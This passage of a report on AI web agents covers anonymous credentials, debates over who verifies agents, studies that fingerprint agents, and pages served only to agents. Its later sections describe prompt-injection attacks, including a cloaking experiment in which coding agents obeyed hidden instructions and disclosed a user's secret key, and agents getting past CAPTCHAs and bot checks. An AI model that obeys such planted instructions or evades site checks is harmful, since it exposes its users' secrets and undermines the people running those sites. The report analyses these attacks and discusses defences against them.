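Everyone who uses a declared agent shares its reputation, much as Tor users share the reputation of their exit nodes. Cloudflare proposes anonymous credentials as a remedy. These let a visitor prove that it meets some condition, such as making no more than 100 requests an hour, without revealing who it is.

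The best-developed system of this kind is Privacy Pass. It was created in 2018 to reduce the number of Cloudflare CAPTCHAs that Tor users faced (Mozilla, 2026). A company called the issuer signs digital tokens for the visitor without seeing them, using a technique called a blind signature. The visitor then sends one token with each request.

A small example shows how this is possible. The issuer's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and each calculation's result is the remainder after division by 55.

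- The agent picks a token number, 9, and a random number to hide it with, 2. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the issuer.
- The issuer signs by computing 17⁷, which leaves 8, and sends 8 back.
- The agent divides by its hiding number, 2, and gets 4. This is the signature the issuer would have produced if it had signed 9 directly.
- The agent gives the site 9 and 4. The site computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 9, so the signature is valid.

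The issuer saw 17 and 8, while the site saw 9 and 4. Even if they compare records, they can't match the token to the visitor who asked for it, because any other token could also have become 17 with a different hiding number. Real systems do the same with numbers more than 600 digits long. The site keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted so nobody can use one twice.

In Cloudflare's version for agents, the user logs in to the AI company, which decides how many tokens each person may have. The AI company has a reason to be strict, because an issuer can stop trusting a company that vouches for too many requests.

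A site can't take back simple tokens that an attacker still holds. A newer scheme, Anonymous Credit Tokens, uses a single credential with a hidden balance. The site checks that the balance is high enough, deducts more for suspicious behaviour than for ordinary browsing, and returns an updated credential. It never sees the balance, so it can't use the number to recognise the visitor. If the site is confident that the visitor is attacking, it can refuse to return the credential.

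Mozilla has built on these ideas in a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it began sketching in May 2026 with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. Sites would accept endorsements from companies where a person already has something that is hard to fake in bulk, such as a paid VPN subscription or an account in good standing. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or its operator could vouch for it.

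*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a similar system for bots. A bot registers with an organisation that checks whether it follows certain rules. The bot then shows a site that it has registered by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns which organisation vouched for the bot, but not which bot it is or who runs it.

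The table compares what each party learns when someone uses a hosted agent to read a page without logging in.

| Method | The site | The issuer | The agent's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The operator's name | No separate issuer | The user's request and the page |
| Privacy Pass token from the AI company's allowance | That an issuer it trusts has vouched for the visitor | That someone the AI company approved wanted tokens, but not where they went | The user's identity, request and the page |
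| PACT with the user's own credentials | That the visitor is under the site's limit | Who the user is, but not which sites they visit | The user's request and the page |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Which organisation vouched for the bot | Who registered the bot, but not which sites it visits | The user's request and the page |

The last column hardly changes, because these methods protect the reader from sites and issuers but not from the operator. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that even with these methods, a bot's network address or fingerprint may reveal it to the site.

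Anonymity also makes some abuse harder to stop. Under Rescorla and Barnes's proposal, a site can't ban one particular bot or audit what it has done. If registration is easy, an attacker can register many times. A dishonest site might also try to tell visitors apart, for instance by acting as its own issuer and giving each visitor a different key. The proposal suggests public checks that everyone receives the same keys, but it is an early draft that has had little security analysis, which Mozilla's design also needs.

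PACT would also leave Amazon's main demand unmet. If an agent carries its user's credentials, the site can tell that the visitor isn't making too many requests, but not that software is making them. Cloudflare argues that sites should care less about whether a visitor is human and more about what it does. That works well for a publisher worried about overload, but a shop that sells advertising, or wants extra checks before an agent changes a delivery address, still needs to know whether the visitor is software.

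### Who decides which agents count

Critics object that verification gives large companies control over who may use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes the signatures but criticises the approval programme that Cloudflare built around them. To get verified bot or signed agent status, an operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. OpenAI meets these requirements easily, but someone whose agent buys paper towels once a month will never send enough traffic to qualify.

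Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in websites relying on its list, because that would make its tools for blocking and charging bots more valuable. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) makes the same criticism of PACT, which Google, Shopify and several browser makers support. In November 2026 a new coalition announced that it would take agent identity to the IETF, but, as Rijo noted, it hasn't named its members, so outsiders can't tell whose interests it represents.

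Web Bot Auth doesn't technically require Cloudflare or any other gatekeeper. Meunier and Major designed it to work between an agent and a site that have never dealt with each other. Anyone with a domain name can publish a key, and any site can check it, as SeatGeek does. But this doesn't help a newcomer much, because a valid signature from an unknown domain gives the site no reason to trust the agent. Many site owners will leave that judgement to whichever security company they already pay.

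Mozilla replies that under PACT each site would choose who enforces its limits, and that enforcer would choose which endorsements to accept. A new company could join without permission from a dominant one, and a visitor without an endorsement would face a CAPTCHA or a login page, as many do today. Mozilla admits that this can't reverse the concentration that already exists. It also compares PACT with attestation, which would let device makers decide what software people may use. Apple has used a form of attestation since 2022, and Google abandoned a broader plan in 2023. PACT is better for small browsers and self-run agents than either Apple's system or Google's plan.

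Cloudflare has set itself a similar standard. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company wrote that anyone must be able to build their own device and browser and still reach the web, and that if a method can't preserve this, "we should stop". Cloudflare's approval programme arguably already fails that test for self-run agents wherever a site admits only agents on the list. The first anonymous credentials Cloudflare tested require the issuer and the site to have the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on sites that use Cloudflare. Other versions avoid this but take more computing.

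For someone who runs an agent at home, the details of registration matter more than the cryptography. Rescorla and Barnes give examples of what an organisation might require before it vouches for a bot. An ordinary person can get a domain name for a few dollars a year, but most people couldn't meet a requirement to have a registered company. No operator wants to register with hundreds of vouching organisations, so the proposal works best with a small number of them, and those few could end up setting the rules for everyone.

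PACT suits the home user better, because an ordinary VPN subscription or a long-standing account could be enough. The agent would have the same standing as its owner and wouldn't need a company behind it or a minimum amount of traffic.

Sites may not wait for any of this. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, already recommends "No signature, no entry" for agents that declare themselves. It also recommends protections that work whether a person or an agent is clicking, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible, and a way to undo mistakes. A bank that adopted only the signature rule would turn away a home agent that declared itself without a signature, but let in one that posed as an ordinary customer using Chrome.

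## Experiments on detecting agents and showing them different pages

A site can record how an agent scrolls, types and clicks, even if the agent poses as an ordinary Chrome user. Amazon's engineers recognised Comet although it identified itself as Chrome, and in 2026 three groups of researchers tested how easily other sites could recognise agents.

### Seven agents on a test site

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded what each visitor's browser reported about itself and what the visitor did on the page. They sent seven agents to the site: ChatGPT agent, Comet, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at a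 random address, so the researchers knew which visitor each record came from.

They then trained a program to sort the visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. They scored it with F1, which falls if the program misses members of a group or puts outsiders into it. A perfect score is 1.

Browser traits, such as fonts and screen size, gave a score of 0.82. Most of the errors came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which sometimes looked identical when they ran on the same kind of computer. Comet's traits matched no other agent's, although it identifies itself as Chrome.

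Behaviour gave a score of 0.999. People moved the pointer in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. People also typed slowly and unevenly, while some agents inserted a whole answer at once and others typed faster than any person could. With both kinds of trait, the program made no mistakes.

Those scores are for tasks the program had seen in training. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, behaviour alone scored between 0.63 and 0.80, while the combination stayed above 0.93. A shop using this method would probably need examples from its own pages. It wouldn't need to watch for long, because the combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity.

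The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and repeated the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself to Cloudflare. The other six agents finished their tasks.

This comparison favours FP-Agent, which had been trained on these seven agents on the same site. It also leaves out Cloudflare's paid products. ChatGPT agent signs its requests, so Cloudflare could presumably recognise it, and the free controls may have let it through because they mainly target crawlers. Still, the only agent that lost access had identified itself by name.

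### Two studies from June

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Each agent made 30 runs through seven pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. Behaviour identified the agent every time. Network traits, such as the way a browser sets up an encrypted connection, did much worse and couldn't distinguish Google's agent from Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

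The perfect score is partly due to the puzzles. Four of the agents skipped the last puzzle in every run, and the program could use the list of pages each visitor had opened. An ordinary shop wouldn't have such an easy clue.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, collected 1,383 visits from six agents, several older automation tools and their own browsers. Using only network addresses, connection details and browser traits, and no data on behaviour, they identified the visitor 99.3% of the time. Some agents have a "stealth" mode, which often made them easier to detect because it made the browser's traits inconsistent.

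A site that can recognise an agent won't necessarily stop it. Fayolle and colleagues put CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free tools and other common defences on their test sites. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got past all of them, and so did Claude for Chrome when it ran on one of the two models they tried. ChatGPT agent, which had identified itself as an agent, got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks.

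The table gives F1 scores for each kind of evidence.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Human visitors | 56 students on their own computers | 30 people on a researcher's laptop | The researchers, on two machines |
| Network traits | Not tested | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested separately | 0.93 |
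| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| All traits collected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All three studies distinguished agents from people, and usually one agent from another. They differ on how much a site can learn without watching behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues learned more from browser traits than Wang and colleagues did, probably because the two teams recorded different traits and tested different agents.

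The studies provide limited evidence about human visitors. In two of them, all the human visits came from one or two of the researchers' own machines, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise those machines. Wang and colleagues had a better sample, but it consisted entirely of students. None of the studies reports testing people who use screen readers or dictation software. Someone who dictates an email address may insert it all at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer. A detector trained on students using a mouse could mistake either person for an agent.

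The results will also become outdated quickly. Each program chose from a set of known agents, and a new product might not fit any of its groups. ChatGPT agent's browser traits changed while Wang and colleagues were testing it, and OpenAI closed Atlas about three months after their study appeared.

### Most real sites let undeclared agents in

Real websites seem to make little use of these methods so far. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent two undeclared agents to 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026 and compared some of the visits with those of 26 people. On the home pages that both groups opened, sites refused the agents 3.5% of the time and the people 3.0%. On later pages, they refused the people at most 0.4% of the time and never refused the agents. The agents didn't log in or buy anything, so the study provides little evidence about checkouts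 and bank accounts, where sites have more reason to be strict.

Websites may hold back from blocking agents partly because they would block some people by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 daily visits come from agents, and its detector correctly identifies 99% of agents and 99% of people. It will flag 990 agents and 990 of the 99,000 people. If the shop blocks everyone it flags, half of those it turns away will be human customers.

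An undeclared agent can therefore still get its user into most public pages, even though a site could detect it with enough effort. Declared software does worse, at least when it is unfamiliar to the site. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves. The home page was unreadable to both programs at 18.9% of all the sites and at 29% of the retailers' sites. In a closer look at four large merchants, three sites refused the declared programs but opened normally when an AI assistant controlled a person's own browser.

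These results suggest that sites penalize programs for declaring themselves, but the researchers sent no undeclared program for comparison. Some of these sites may refuse all automated visitors, or all visitors from Canada, where the test ran. The programs also carried no signature, and a site might well admit ChatGPT agent but refuse an unfamiliar research tool.

### What the false name does for the reader's privacy

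An agent's false name hides less than it appears to when the user reads the news without logging in. A publisher that records behaviour may still work out which agent the reader uses, the same information a signed request would have contained. Knowing the agent can also help the publisher single out the reader. If one in a thousand of a site's million readers uses a particular agent, recognising it narrows the possibilities to a thousand people.

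Using an agent does offer some protection, because sites can recognise people by how they browse. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people, by Crichton and colleagues, in which users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a session. When an agent does the scrolling and typing, the site records the agent's habits instead of the user's, whether or not the agent is declared.

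Disguised agents may make privacy worse for everyone else, including people who have never used an agent, because a publisher has to record the pointer movements and typing of all its Chrome visitors to find the agents among them.

Agents can also let in more trackers than their users would. Sakib and colleagues logged one agent's clicks on 445 sites and found that it explicitly accepted tracking 201 times and rejected it once. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, scripts loaded from an average of nine new outside domains, compared with one after an ordinary click. The researchers had told the agent to clear anything that blocked the page, so a different instruction might have changed its choices.

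On pages that people had also visited, the agents met about 1.7 times as many tracking companies. Much of the difference came from the agents staying longer. When the researchers limited the count to as many seconds as the person had spent on the page, the difference disappeared for one agent and shrank for the other. In an AI browser, those trackers run on the user's own device, so a setting that told the agent to reject tracking would help the user more than giving the agent a false name.

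### Pages that only an agent sees

The best argument for concealment is that a site which recognises an agent can treat it worse than it would treat a person. It could raise the price, steer the agent towards a product that earns the site more, or give the agent instructions that the user never sees. Researchers have shown that some of this is possible.

Zychlinski (2025) built a small software documentation site for *A Whole New World*. People saw the ordinary page, but when the server detected an agent, it sent a different page with instructions for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski tested this on Cursor, a programming tool, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three disclosed the key.

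The demonstration used one internal site, models that are more than a year old, and a coding tool with access to the user's files. A shopping agent without that access couldn't have revealed the same key, though it might reveal an address or order history.

The security company SPLX used a simpler method. Its test sites checked the visitor's declared name and served altered pages to AI products. According to The Hacker News (2025), the targets included the crawlers that ChatGPT and Perplexity use. SPLX points out that a single rule like this could change what an AI product tells many people. An agent that called itself Chrome would have received the normal page, so this experiment is the clearest support for concealment.

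A site can steer agents without detecting them. In the simulated marketplace of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), sellers gained market share by rewriting their product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents. A seller can show the same description to every visitor, so a concealed agent would read it too.

### Prices and hostile text on real sites

Much less evidence of this comes from real use. No published study appears to have compared the prices a shop shows agents with the prices it shows people at the same moment.

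Such a study would be difficult, because people already see different prices. In September 2025, Consumer Reports had 437 volunteers fill identical baskets at the same time from the same Safeway and Target stores. It found several prices for 74% of the products, and the same eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79. If an agent saw $4.79 and a person saw $3.99, the difference might have another cause. Researchers would need many matched pairs of visits, with the same account history and location, before they could attribute the difference to the agent label.

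Hiding the agent also doesn't change prices that a shop bases on the customer's account, and US regulators are more concerned with those. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy against businesses that use personal data to set individual prices without disclosing it. A surcharge for all agents might fall outside this policy, since the shop would need no data about the person.

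The idea of charging by identity is more developed for access to pages. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) proposes that publishers could charge different companies' crawlers different prices, since crawlers identify themselves when they open paid content. The crawler's operator would pay, at least at first.

Hostile text, by contrast, is already on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found instructions to AI systems across the web, most of them copied from a small number of templates. Some were meant to improve a company's reputation, and others to protect a site's content or expose bots. Palo Alto Networks found a case of text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Google scanned the web and found a range of attempts, including harmless pranks.

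According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google saw malicious cases of indirect prompt injection rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The most common technique is invisible text, which is sent to every visitor, so an agent reads it however it identifies itself. This makes the scans weak evidence in favor of concealing agents. They are also a poor way to find pages like Zychlinski's, because you can't tell from a single copy of a page whether agents get a different one.

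### Hostile sites can recognise disguised agents too

An agent that gives a false name gets past a site that checks only names. But Zychlinski's attack can also use network addresses, browser traits and behaviour, which worked very well in the three detection studies. An attacker can use this evidence to find disguised agents as easily as a shop can.

A disguise may still delay detection. A site has to send its first page before it can observe the visitor's behaviour, and Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on a user's own device connect in much the same way as ordinary browsers. The first page will therefore often be the one meant for people. Once that page has loaded, though, a script on it can examine the browser, track what the visitor does and change the text.

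Mistakes also matter less to an attacker. The shop in the earlier example would lose customers if it blocked the 990 people it had wrongly flagged. A malicious site could give those people a page with invisible instructions and lose nothing, because they wouldn't notice. It could even skip detection and put the text on everyone's page. Concealment therefore works best against sites that might refuse or overcharge an agent but would lose customers by annoying people, and worst against the sites users have most reason to fear, which are those that try to steal from them.

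Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their technical traits to blend in with people, but the problems Fayolle and colleagues found with stealth modes suggest that this is hard to do well. Zychlinski's recommendation to split the agent in two looks more durable. One model reads the untrusted page and has almost no powers, while another plans the task and never sees the page's raw text. If a page contained instructions to reveal a secret key, the model reading it would not have the key. An operator could build a declared agent this way just as easily as a disguised one.
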